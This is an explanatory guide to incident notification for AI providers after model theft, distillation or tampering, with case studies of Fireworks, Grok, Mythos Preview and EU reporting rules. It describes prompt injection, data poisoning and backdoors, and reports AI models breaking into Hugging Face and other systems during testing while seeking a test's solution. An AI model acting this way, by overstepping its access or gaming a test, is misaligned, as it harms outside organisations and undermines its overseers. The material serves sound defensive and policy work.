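# Notifying customers and regulators when an AI model is stolen, manipulated or altered without authorisation

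## What can be done to a model and who needs to know

A provider is an organisation that develops an AI model and supplies it to others, either as a service over the internet or as files that customers run themselves. Providers sometimes discover that someone has copied, manipulated or changed a model without permission. They then have to decide whom to tell, how quickly, and how much evidence to provide. Laws and contracts settle some of these questions, and providers must use their own judgement for the rest. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois all require developers of the most capable models to report certain incidents.

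Who the provider needs to notify depends on what happened and which part of the model it affected. A bank that uses the model to answer customers' questions wants to know whether last week's answers were sound, while a security agency is more likely to ask who now has a copy.

### The parts of a deployed model

Customers use "the model" to mean several components that work together. The weights are the numbers that make up the trained model, often many billions of them, and they are learned from training data. Anyone with a full copy of the weights can run the model. Serving software loads the weights onto machines, passes requests to the model and returns its answers. A system prompt gives the model standing instructions before a user's first message, and filters block or rewrite some requests and answers.

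| Part | Who can usually reach it |
|---|---|
| Weights | A small group of the provider's staff and any cloud company that runs the model; everyone, if the provider publishes the files |
| System prompt | The provider's staff; customers often add instructions of their own; users can sometimes read it |
| Filters | The provider's staff, and customers who add their own |
| Serving software | Whoever operates the machines: the provider, a hosting company, or a customer running downloaded files |
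| Training data | The provider's staff and data suppliers; for data from the public web, anyone who can publish a page |

Several firms often share one model. The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) divides the work among developers, who create or adapt a model; system operators, who deploy it; data custodians, who control the data; and end-users. One firm can hold more than one role. Fireworks AI, for example, hosts openly published models for other businesses. A break-in there can expose a customer's modified version of a model even if the intruder never enters the customer's or the original developer's systems.

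Official lists of what to protect sometimes omit parts that people attack. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 115*, from the preamble to the EU's AI Act, lists weights, algorithms, servers and data sets as things to secure, but not system prompts. One of the best-known unauthorised alterations so far was a change to a system prompt.

### Copying, manipulation and alteration

Copying gives someone else the model or something close to it, and the most direct way to do it is to take the weights. Fireworks told customers in November 2026 that an intruder had reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Secrets are the keys and passwords that software uses to log in to other software. Customers can't tell from the word "incomplete" alone how usable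 the models are, because a model missing most of its layers is close to useless, while one missing a small component may be easy to repair.

The slower route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Providers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but it becomes a form of copying when an outsider does it without permission. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of running over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The distiller never has access to the weights, but ends up with a different model that has picked up some of the original's skills, in this case mainly coding, reasoning and using software tools. Anthropic argues that such a model is unlikely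 to keep the original's safeguards. Anthropic competes with the firms it accuses, but the argument is plausible because a laboratory that collects millions of answers about coding has collected few examples of a model refusing a dangerous request.

An outside attacker can manipulate a model without access to the provider's systems by putting something where the model will read it. In prompt injection, the attacker writes text that the model is meant to treat as an instruction. For example, an email might contain a hidden line telling an office assistant to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The attack doesn't change the model's weights, and its effect usually ends with the session, though an assistant that saves notes for later can save the attacker's instruction too.

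In data poisoning, an attacker plants training data that changes how the trained model behaves, for instance by editing web pages that a provider is likely to collect. The damage is in the model's weights, so it affects every customer of that model until the provider retrains or replaces it. The UK government warns that developers are likely to discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Its code of practice therefore asks them to record where and when they obtained each piece of public data, so that they can check later reports of poisoning against the data they collected.

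A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. A coding model might normally write sound programs but insert a security hole when a request mentions a certain company. One way to plant a backdoor is to poison the training data, but an employee with access to the training run could plant the same one, so a provider that finds a backdoor still does not know whether the culprit came from outside.

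Unauthorised alteration is a change to the weights, system prompt, filters or serving software by someone without the right to make it. The standard example is from May 2025, when Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, gave answers that included theories about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said in a statement printed by VentureBeat that someone had modified Grok's prompt to direct a specific response on a political topic, bypassing the usual review for such changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI investigated and reversed the change. The company also promised checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, which suggests that an insider made the change. An intruder with an employee's login could have made the same edit, and users would have seen the same answers.

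Some incidents involve only unauthorised use of a model, with no copying or changes. Criminals steal a company's login to a model and resell the access, a practice that security firms call LLMjacking. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google's investigators have seen fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) covers an incident in April 2026 in which outsiders reportedly got into the model by guessing where it was located. The group reportedly had only access to the model, although "leaked" in the headline could suggest that the weights got out.

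After plain misuse, a provider mostly needs to warn the account holders who will be billed, because the answers other customers get are unaffected. But the provider's first classification of an incident may be wrong. Distillation looks like ordinary account fraud until someone notices what the questions have in common. Fireworks linked its intrusion to a group that sells stolen access to models. That business doesn't require model weights, but investigators found that the intruder had reached partial weights.

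### What each recipient can do with a notice

A customer who knows about a breach can stop using the affected service. On 9 October 2026, Fireworks told Uber about its break-in, and Uber cut its data connections the same day, according to a timeline in *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compiled from the companies' statements. Greig reported that Notion, which makes workplace software, disconnected its systems from Fireworks, deleted its data there and switched off a feature that had relied on Fireworks.

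A customer can stop using a model more easily if it has a substitute ready. In June 2026 Notion withdrew one Anthropic model, Fable 5, and moved the automated agents that used it to another, Opus 4.8. Notion said it did this to comply with company and US policy, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026). Customers would need to make much the same switch if a model were compromised.

Rolling back means returning to a version from before the change. The UK government recommends that system operators be able to restore a "known good state", but a customer who reaches the model over the internet can go back only to versions that the provider still offers. To recheck past outputs, the customer needs its own logs and needs the provider to tell it the exposure window, which is the period in which customers could have received output from the altered model. A lender that knows the window can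 redo, for example, nine days of loan assessments, instead of having to redo every assessment it has made or none.

Customers have less to do when a model is copied, because theft of the weights does not change the answers they receive. They can check whether their data or modified models were also stolen, and they can replace any keys that the compromised company held. Replacing keys may be the urgent step. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, said that a key it had issued to Fireworks gave access to a store of its records, and that credentials in those records led to a tampered software extension. Cursor's marketplace served that extension for about 11 hours on 29 October, more than three weeks after Fireworks first noticed the misuse of its own credentials. David cautions that no public statement confirms that the incidents at Uber, Cursor and Notion came from a single intrusion.

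Some firms sit between the host and the end-user and can act for many customers at once. OpenRouter, which passes requests to the companies that host models, dropped three hosts after researchers found that attackers had been stealing prompts from them for months, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). The attackers stole only prompts, but an intermediary could respond to a tampered model in the same way.

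Other providers can look for the same intruder. Anthropic based its case against the three laboratories partly on evidence from industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms, and it now shares technical indicators with other laboratories, cloud companies and authorities. Sharing helps because any one company sees only part of the campaign. The resellers who supplied the accounts spread their traffic over Anthropic's own service and several cloud platforms, and one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at a time.

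Sometimes a company other than the one attacked can explain the incident. On 16 July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for public download, announced an intrusion in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent. It had found no evidence of tampering with the public models, which anyone who had recently downloaded one needed to know. Within a week, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible and had been trying to obtain the solution to an internal test called ExploitGym. OpenAI released preliminary findings "to help defenders understand what happened" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026).

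Authorities can warn people the provider cannot reach. On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber-defence agency CISA published a joint advisory on distillation. MeriTalk reported that it named six Chinese companies and listed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI among the targets. Anthropic had named three companies in February, when it wrote about its own traffic. The agencies' list may be longer because they could draw on more than one provider's records.

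Authorities can also investigate and sue. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over allegedly unsafe testing, including the Hugging Face intrusion, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The suit concerns the testing, not the disclosure, but lawyers at other providers have probably noticed that it came four months after OpenAI acknowledged its part in the intrusion. A provider that fears a lawsuit has a reason to delay disclosure or keep it vague, which is one argument for fixed legal deadlines.

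### Where the personal-data routine breaks down

Most large companies already have a routine for leaks of personal data. They work out whose records were leaked, write to those people, reset passwords and file the forms. Parts of that routine also work for a compromised model, but it fails in two places.

Nobody can recall stolen model weights or reset them like a stolen password. The thief can keep running the model on their own machines, without the provider's filters or logs, and the provider can't cut off access by closing an account. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), therefore concentrated on preventing theft. Some personal data, such as a date of birth, can't be reset either, but a company that loses it has a list of the people concerned and can write to them. A provider that loses its weights has no such list, because the eventual victims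 may be people who have never used the model. This makes it less important to notify customers and more important to notify authorities and other providers, who have some chance of spotting the copy in use.

Customers can also have trouble checking whether a model has been changed. Those who run downloaded files can check them with a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does. The UK government's code requires developers who follow it to publish hashes for the model components they hand to others. A matching hash proves only that the file is the one the developer released, so it won't reveal a backdoor that was already there. Customers who use the model over the internet have no file to check. They see only its answers, and because the same question often produces different wording from one run to the next, a small change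 can go unnoticed.

In February 2025, three months before the "white genocide" answers, an xAI employee added an instruction for Grok to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Users spotted the change because they could read Grok's system prompt, and xAI reversed it after they pointed it out, Fortune (2025) reported. Few customers can read the system prompt of the model they use. The UK government recommends that developers keep a log of changes to system prompts, but lets them decide whether to show it to anyone else. After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. This makes one of the five parts public, but readers still have to trust that the published prompt is the one running.

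## Deciding whether an event calls for notice

Laws and contracts leave most decisions about notice to the provider. A provider that must report an event to one authority may still have to decide whether to tell customers, other providers or the public, and many events that somebody should hear about fall below every legal threshold for reporting.

For most events, a provider can decide whether to give notice by asking four questions: what the event affected, how sure the provider is of what happened, whether the people it might tell could act on the news, and whether telling them would help the intruder. This is a working method with no legal force. The provider should ask the last two questions separately for each possible recipient, since a warning that is useless to a customer may be urgent for a cloud company.

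### The four questions

The provider first works out which part of the model the event affected, and whether the intruder could use, copy or change that part. A changed model puts customers at risk, while a copied one mainly endangers other people. If the intruder's login allowed both copying and changes, the provider should assume both happened until it has compared the live files with a trusted copy. The decision also depends on what the model can do. The theft of a small, old model may hurt only its owner. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, by contrast, found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers during testing, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* (2026).

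Three grades of certainty are enough: suspected, likely and confirmed. An empty log may only mean that nothing was being recorded, and the common mistake is to read it as evidence that nothing happened. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological-weapons requests did not run on traffic from the outside contractors who give feedback on its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). About 50,000 people had this access. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught, so that record would have been empty whatever the contractors did. Anthropic had to run another model over the saved transcripts. Staff then read the 62 flagged conversations that had not come from its own teams or from deliberate tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.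 The cause was an internal mistake, but an intruder who switched off a filter could leave the same gap.

The provider can check whether a recipient can act by trying to finish the sentence "When you get this, you should...". A customer might replace a key, pause a feature or recheck several days of work. An authority might open an investigation or warn companies the provider has no contact with. If the provider can't finish the sentence sensibly, that recipient can wait for a fuller account.

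A notice can alert an intruder who still has access that the provider has detected them, and it can teach others a method that still works. Both risks shrink once the provider has locked the intruder out and fixed the vulnerability. They are therefore mostly reasons to delay a notice or leave details out of it, and rarely justify telling nobody.

### Six events

The events in this table are invented, and run from the least serious to the most.

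| Event | How sure | Who could act on the news | Would telling help the intruder? | Whom to tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tries a former employee's password on the server that stores the weights, and the login fails | Confirmed that it failed | Nobody outside the company | No | Security staff only |
| A thief runs the model with one customer's key | Confirmed | That customer | No | The customer, the same day |
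| Thousands of linked accounts collect answers to train another model | Likely | Other providers, cloud companies, authorities | Somewhat: the operators may change their methods | Those three groups, privately; the public later |
| An employee changes the system prompt without permission, and customers get altered answers for nine hours | Confirmed | Everyone who received answers in those hours | No, once the provider has reversed the change | Those customers, at once; the public too, if the public uses the model |
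| A server that can read the weights sends out a large, unexplained burst of data | Suspected | The company that runs the server, authorities | Yes, if the intruder is still inside | Both, by a private channel; others as the evidence firms up |
| Investigators establish that an outsider has a full copy of the weights | Confirmed | Authorities, other providers, customers whose modified models sat beside the weights | Not after the provider has closed the access | Authorities within hours, then the others who can act; all customers and the public once the intruder is out |

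Failed logins would deserve more attention if someone had tried two hundred staff accounts in one night with the correct passwords and only the second login step had stopped them. That would suggest a stolen list of passwords, which may also include staff at other companies.

An unexplained burst of outgoing data is the hardest case, because it may mean the provider has lost its weights or may be only a badly scheduled backup. Certainty could take weeks, so it makes more sense to set a different threshold for notifying each recipient. Let p be the probability that the event is real, B what the recipient saves by acting now if it is real, and C what the recipient wastes by acting if it isn't. Notifying the recipient is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (B + C).

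Suppose a customer needs one hour to replace a key and would lose 100 hours if it left a stolen key in place. The threshold for notifying it is then 1/101, so a suspicion of about 1% is enough. If the customer would instead have to withdraw the model, wasting 40 hours if the alarm is false and saving 60 hours of rework if it is real, the threshold rises to 40%. Nobody will know these numbers precisely, but even rough guesses show that the certainty needed before giving notice varies from case to case. A false alarm usually takes an authority a phone call and some staff time, so it makes sense to tell authorities about a serious suspicion well before telling customers.

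After a confirmed theft, a company can reasonably notify most customers later than the authorities, because the theft hasn't changed the answers those customers get from the model. Whether to notify the public is harder to decide. If the stolen model is good at finding software flaws, anyone who maintains software has a reason to install security updates faster, but they can't know that unless someone tells them.

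### Why tell people early

One company's disclosure can show other companies where to look. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during testing. Anthropic then searched its own test records and announced nine days later that it had found similar cases. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and six runs, in three incidents, in which one got into another organisation's systems. Anthropic said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment online (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, points out that Anthropic hadn't noticed any of these incidents until OpenAI's case prompted the search. In these cases the provider's model broke into other systems rather than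 being attacked itself, but the same reasoning applies when a model is stolen or altered.

Anthropic says it publishes its own failures partly to get other developers to check for the same gaps, according to The Next Web, which added that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. If that is right, very few companies have so far provided this benefit.

Preparing material for an outsider can also turn up incidents that an internal search missed. Anthropic found a fourth incident in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

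Providers also have a more self-interested reason to give notice. If a provider stays silent, staff or intruders may still reveal the event, or reporters may ask about it. The provider then has to respond to someone else's account, often before it has finished its own investigation.

### Reasons to wait

The best reason to delay notice is that an intruder still has access. A public statement would alert them, and they would hurry to copy what they can, delete logs and set up another way in. Private notice avoids this risk as long as the intruder can't read it, which rules out email or chat on a network they may have entered. The delay should also end with a specific step, such as changing the last stolen password, because otherwise a company can say it is still containing the problem for months. When Anthropic learned in April 2026 that contractors were using its models without permission,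 it contained the problem within 90 minutes, so this reason would have justified waiting only that long.

Police may ask a provider to keep quiet while they watch a suspect. The provider can't use such a request as a reason for not telling the police. These requests are usually about publicity, so the provider should ask whether it may still privately warn the few firms that need to cut off access. It should also get the request in writing, with an end date, and check it against any legal deadline that is already running.

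False alarms do damage because customers who dismantle a working system for nothing will be slower to respond next time. But the best recent evidence on hasty disclosure shows a different error. In an assessment of its July incidents, Anthropic (2026) said that it had relied on an AI agent to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. The search missed the transcripts of a fourth incident, from January 2026. Haste therefore made the first account incomplete, but the three incidents in it were real. A provider can guard against both errors by stating how sure it is and what it has not yet searched. Private notice helps when there are only a few recipients who would lose little by acting on a false alarm, but much less when the provider would have to write to every customer, because a letter to thousands of firms will reach the press.

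Liability is the weakest of these reasons for delay, since it protects only the provider. A plaintiff can later quote a mistake in a first notice, so it is fair to let a lawyer read the draft. But silence also creates legal and political trouble. After the July disclosure, members of Congress asked Anthropic in a letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) which events it had disclosed to governments, affected parties or the public, and whether the three incidents were the only ones. A provider that has sent dated notices can answer the first question by producing them. Sending a notice privately does little to reduce liability, because opposing lawyers can often obtain it.

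Some evidence supports the fear of imitation. The outsiders who reached Mythos Preview located it partly by using details of Anthropic's past practices, which had leaked in a breach at Mercor, a company that trains and recruits people for AI work. Even small facts about how a provider arranges its systems can help an intruder. That is a good reason to leave the method out of a public notice, but it doesn't justify keeping the event itself secret.

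In its August 2026 Risk Report, a public assessment of the dangers its models pose, Anthropic described weaknesses in its internal monitoring in general terms but kept the specific ways to switch the monitoring off for an unredacted version, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It may have cut too much elsewhere. When Anthropic asked Claude to review the draft, Claude objected that the company had removed an entire incident that it could have published in an abstract form. The Next Web reports that Anthropic called Claude's criticisms fair.

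People who run similar systems need to know the attack method so they can fix the same vulnerability. Security agencies control the sharing of such details with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that set how widely recipients may share a document. Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), a bulletin from California's state cybersecurity centre, carries the label "CLEAR", which permits publication. The stricter labels require recipients to control how they store and share a document. A provider could send the technical details to hosts and other providers under one of those stricter labels and publish a shorter notice the same day.

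### OpenAI's internal forum, 2023

Early in 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. The intruder did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees at an all-hands meeting in April 2023, but the public did not find out until July 2024, from a New York Times story that relied on two unnamed people. The Star reprinted the story as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024).

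According to those two people, the executives did not make the news public because the intruder had stolen no information about customers or partners, and because they saw no danger to national security. They believed the intruder was a private person with no known ties to any foreign state. OpenAI did not inform the FBI or any other law enforcement agency.

The answers to the four questions mostly support the decision not to write to customers. The intruder accessed design information, not the model that customers were using. The event was confirmed, but customers who heard about it would have had nothing to replace, switch off or recheck.

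OpenAI's decision not to tell the FBI is harder to defend. The second reason depends on who the intruder was, and the report gives only what the executives believed. An investigating agency can compare an intrusion with others it has seen and demand records from internet companies, which OpenAI could not do. "No known ties" is also a weak finding if the people who looked had few ways to discover any. A confidential call would have had little downside for OpenAI and could have tested the assumption that the rest of its decision depended on. Other AI companies could also have used a private warning, since someone who wants one company's design notes may well want another's.

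In OpenAI's favour, the stakes looked lower then. The same story cites studies by OpenAI, Anthropic and others that found the AI of the time was not significantly more dangerous than search engines. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, said the theft of the company's latest technology would probably not be hugely harmful to society. A provider couldn't safely rely on that reasoning today for a model that finds previously unknown flaws in every major operating system.

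Some employees worried at the time that a foreign government could steal the technology in the same way. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a technical program manager, sent the board a memo arguing that OpenAI was doing too little to stop foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI later dismissed him. He said the dismissal was politically motivated, and the company denied that his concerns had led to it. In the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's fuller reprint, *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a spokesperson disputed his account of OpenAI's security and said the company had addressed the incident and told its board before he joined. OpenAI therefore escalated the breach internally, but it officially told nobody independent of the company, and outsiders learned of it only when two people spoke to a reporter.

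### Claude Mythos Preview, 2026

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It offered the model only to about fifty organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had a similar model. On the same day, a few people from a private online forum gained access to it. The public learned of this on 21 April from Bloomberg's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026), which cited documents and an unnamed person familiar with the matter.

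One member of the group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group combined that person's login with the details leaked from Mercor, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The members gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration. They said they had used the model regularly, but not for cybersecurity, reportedly to avoid detection. If that was the motive, their restraint is not very reassuring, because they would have chosen tasks that Anthropic's monitoring was unlikely to flag.

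In its first statement, Anthropic said it was investigating "a report claiming unauthorized access" through one of its vendors' environments, and had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm that the access had happened or say how many people were involved. That was reasonable for a first day, but it left room for other people's claims. On 23 April Quiroz-Gutierrez repeated Bloomberg's statement that the group still had access, and quoted a security executive who concluded that China must already have breached the model too, and whose only evidence was that a random online forum had managed it.

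California's cybersecurity centre, Cal-CSIC, published its bulletin on 28 April. It said that "open-source reporting" indicated that three individuals had gained unauthorised access to Mythos, a restricted Anthropic model. It added that Anthropic had revoked the access and reported no other access-control concerns. For the claim that the individuals got in through a vendor, Cal-CSIC cited a Reuters story of 22 April. That story, carried by Arab News as *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026), only relayed Bloomberg's reporting, which relied on an unnamed person and some documents.

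The bulletin cites the press, although it also directs readers to the centre's own channel for reports under California's frontier AI law. Anthropic may have reported the incident there confidentially, or the incident may have fallen outside the law's definition. The bulletin dates the model's release to 14 April, a week later than The Next Web does. A reader who relied on the bulletin could have concluded that the outsiders had the model for one week when they probably had it for two.

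Most of the bulletin's advice would have been sound even without the break-in. It told public bodies to turn on multi-factor login, protect administrators' accounts, install urgent security updates faster and examine their dependence on outside software suppliers. The centre said the break-in didn't change its view of the model's abilities, but did show that preview environments and vendor portals were part of the risk. The bulletin listed no accounts, addresses or dates that readers could search for.

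Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August gave a fuller account. It differs from the press reports in some details, but the month, the vendor route and the length of access all match, so it very probably describes the same incident. According to ai.rud.is, contractors at data-labelling vendors exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. They could use Mythos Preview for roughly two weeks, but took no weights and saw no customer data. The Next Web adds that Anthropic first learned of the problem from an outside tip, and that the model had been running without its blocking filters for biological weapons. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. thezvi agreed that biological misuse was unlikely and said his main worry would be distillation.

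Applying the four questions, Anthropic would have given this news to only a few parties. The outsiders could use the model but could not copy its weights or change it, so ordinary customers had nothing to do. The other vendors on the same platform could have checked their own keys, and the Glasswing partners could have reviewed who held their logins. The National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing centre already had access to the model, according to SiliconANGLE, and would have wanted to know who else did. Once Anthropic had closed the route, telling any of them would not have helped the intruders. Anthropic may have told them privately.

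The public statement could have come sooner and contained more. Within days, Anthropic knew enough to tell the state, directly or at least through a public statement, that it had revoked the access. A statement of the same length that gave the dates of access and ruled out theft of the weights would have answered most of the speculation. Investigators may not have been able to rule out theft in April, but it's hard to see why the public had to wait until August.

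### What providers have promised governments

The large AI companies publish safety frameworks that describe how they will handle dangerous models. A promise to tell a government if someone steals or tampers with a model would fit naturally there, but none of the five Western developers in the table has clearly made one. Anthropic's current wording is from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). The other entries come from a November 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices.

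| Provider | Operative words | When they apply |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | "may provide public notice" | After a proven breach of the policy that involves a material safety risk |
| Anthropic, earlier policy | "will notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" | When a model needs stronger protections than Anthropic's second safety level |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" | When a model reaches a dangerous level of ability and poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
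| OpenAI | No commitment found | |
| Meta | No commitment found | |
| xAI | No commitment found | |

The existing promises concern a model's capabilities rather than theft or tampering. Anthropic's earlier wording committed it to tell the government if it had built a model that needed stronger protection, but not to report a failure of that protection. Google DeepMind's sentence could cover a theft, since a stolen model might well pose an unmitigated risk, but "aim to" commits the company to very little. The survey also found no published procedures at any of the five companies for reporting serious incidents.

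Anthropic's current policy discusses the theft of weights at length as a danger to guard against, but the nearest thing to a duty of notice is in its section on governance. If a staff member's report of non-compliance proves correct and involves a material safety risk, Anthropic "will promptly notify the Board", while telling the public is optional. A theft by an outsider might not breach the policy, in which case this duty would not apply. Anthropic also promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months and to disclose any redactions, so a serious theft would likely become known eventually. But a government that first learned of the theft from one of these reports would find out months late.

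The survey entries may be out of date, because companies revise these documents often. Anthropic alone issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Some commitments may also appear in other documents. Anthropic says in its policy that it handles legal duties separately, and one of the documents it uses for this is the compliance framework it published in December 2025 for California's law. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025), the framework describes how the company would respond to a safety incident. Anthropic can't choose to drop this framework as it could a voluntary promise, because the law requires it.

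Companies sometimes do better than their written commitments. In its September 2026 report on criminals and spies who had misused Claude, Anthropic (2026) said it had shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". But a company is more comfortable reporting someone else's wrongdoing than its own loss, and "where appropriate" leaves it to judge when to report.

The Chinese developer Z.ai told the Future of Life Institute in a survey that it had set up a 24-hour protocol and named contacts for communicating with government agencies about specific risks, such as biological or cyber ones. The survey found nothing as specific from the Western companies, but Z.ai's answer is self-reported and is not a public pledge to report theft.

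Four of the Western companies have gone further in sharing information with each other than with governments. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an information-sharing agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, that expressly covers "unauthorized access or manipulation of frontier models". The institute found no public evidence that xAI shares incident data with other companies. It is unclear how the agreement works in practice, including whether a member must report an incident and how quickly. The agreement does weaken one excuse for not disclosing a theft, because a member that discovers one already has a private channel to three of its main competitors.

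## Reports due in the European Union

A company that supplies one of the most capable AI models in the European Union must by law report serious incidents, regardless of what it promises in its own safety framework. The EU AI Act's *Article 55* requires the company to keep track of such incidents, document them, and report relevant information and possible corrective measures "without undue delay". The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and where appropriate to national authorities. Article 55 doesn't set a deadline in days or mention customers.

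The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the European Commission endorsed in August 2025, gives providers that sign it five days to report stolen model weights. Signatories can rely on the Code to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Act, however, defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, and a theft may not have caused any known harm. A signatory should still plan to report within five days. A provider that hasn't signed can reasonably argue that it owes no report until harm appears, though relying on that argument would be risky.

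### Who has to report

Article 55 applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act's definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, tie this risk to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The experts who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code that covers incidents, assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties.

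*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code. X signed only the safety chapter, and Meta didn't sign. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* (2025) adds that a provider still has the systemic-risk duties if it publishes its model openly. Models released in the EU before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

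A company that only hosts other firms' models, as Fireworks does, usually isn't their provider under the Act, because it doesn't develop them or put its own name on them. If an intruder copies a model from the host's servers, the developer may owe the report while the host holds most of the evidence. The developer can't meet a five-day deadline if the host takes two weeks to tell it about the break-in.

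Unreleased models may be the ones most worth stealing, but the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. However, the preamble text on the AI Act Service Desk refers to incidents caused by the "development or use" of a model, and the Code covers a model's whole life, including development before release. A signatory should therefore treat the theft of an unreleased model like any other theft.

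### Deadlines for signatories

Commitment 9 of the Code sets the deadline for the first report according to what the model's involvement led to, directly or indirectly.

| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including exfiltration of weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
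| Serious harm to someone's physical or mental health, to property or to the environment, or an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadlines run from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. They also apply when the provider suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that the model led to the event, so it can't wait for proof. A theft rated "likely" on the scale of suspected, likely and confirmed is enough. The Code allows for "exceptional circumstances" but gives no examples, so a provider that wants more time should ask the AI Office before the deadline passes.

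Until an incident is resolved, the provider must send an updated report at least every four weeks. The final report is due within 60 days of resolution. For example, a provider that learns on Monday 1 February 2027 that someone has copied its weights must send the first report by Saturday 6 February, since the Code makes no exception for weekends. If it files that day, the updates are due by 6 March and 3 April. If it resolves the incident on 20 April, the final report is due by 19 June. Providers must keep their documentation for at least five years from the date of the document or the incident, whichever is later.

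It is hard to say when a theft of weights is resolved, because nobody can get the stolen copy back. Under the European Commission's Code, an incident is resolved once the provider has adopted measures to rectify the harm, "if possible", and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A provider could argue that it had done this within a few weeks, even if the thief was still running the model. A more careful provider would treat the incident as unresolved at least until it had worked out what someone could do with the model without its filters.

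The Code defines exfiltration more broadly than most engineers would. It covers "access or transfer of weights or associated assets of a model" from secure storage, whether by an unauthorised person or by the model itself. An intruder who opened the weights but copied nothing therefore meets the definition. This helps a provider decide quickly whether an incident qualifies, since it can often establish within five days that a stolen login could read the weights, but may need weeks to find out whether the files were transferred. The Code doesn't define "associated assets", but they plausibly include training code and partly trained versions of the model.

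The outsiders who gained access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 could only send it requests, so their access alone wouldn't count as exfiltration. It might still count as a serious cybersecurity breach, depending on how they got in and what they did with the model.

### A theft with no known harm

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, a serious incident is an "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This definition does not list cybersecurity breaches. The Code adds that category, but its glossary provides that the Act's definitions prevail if the two conflict.

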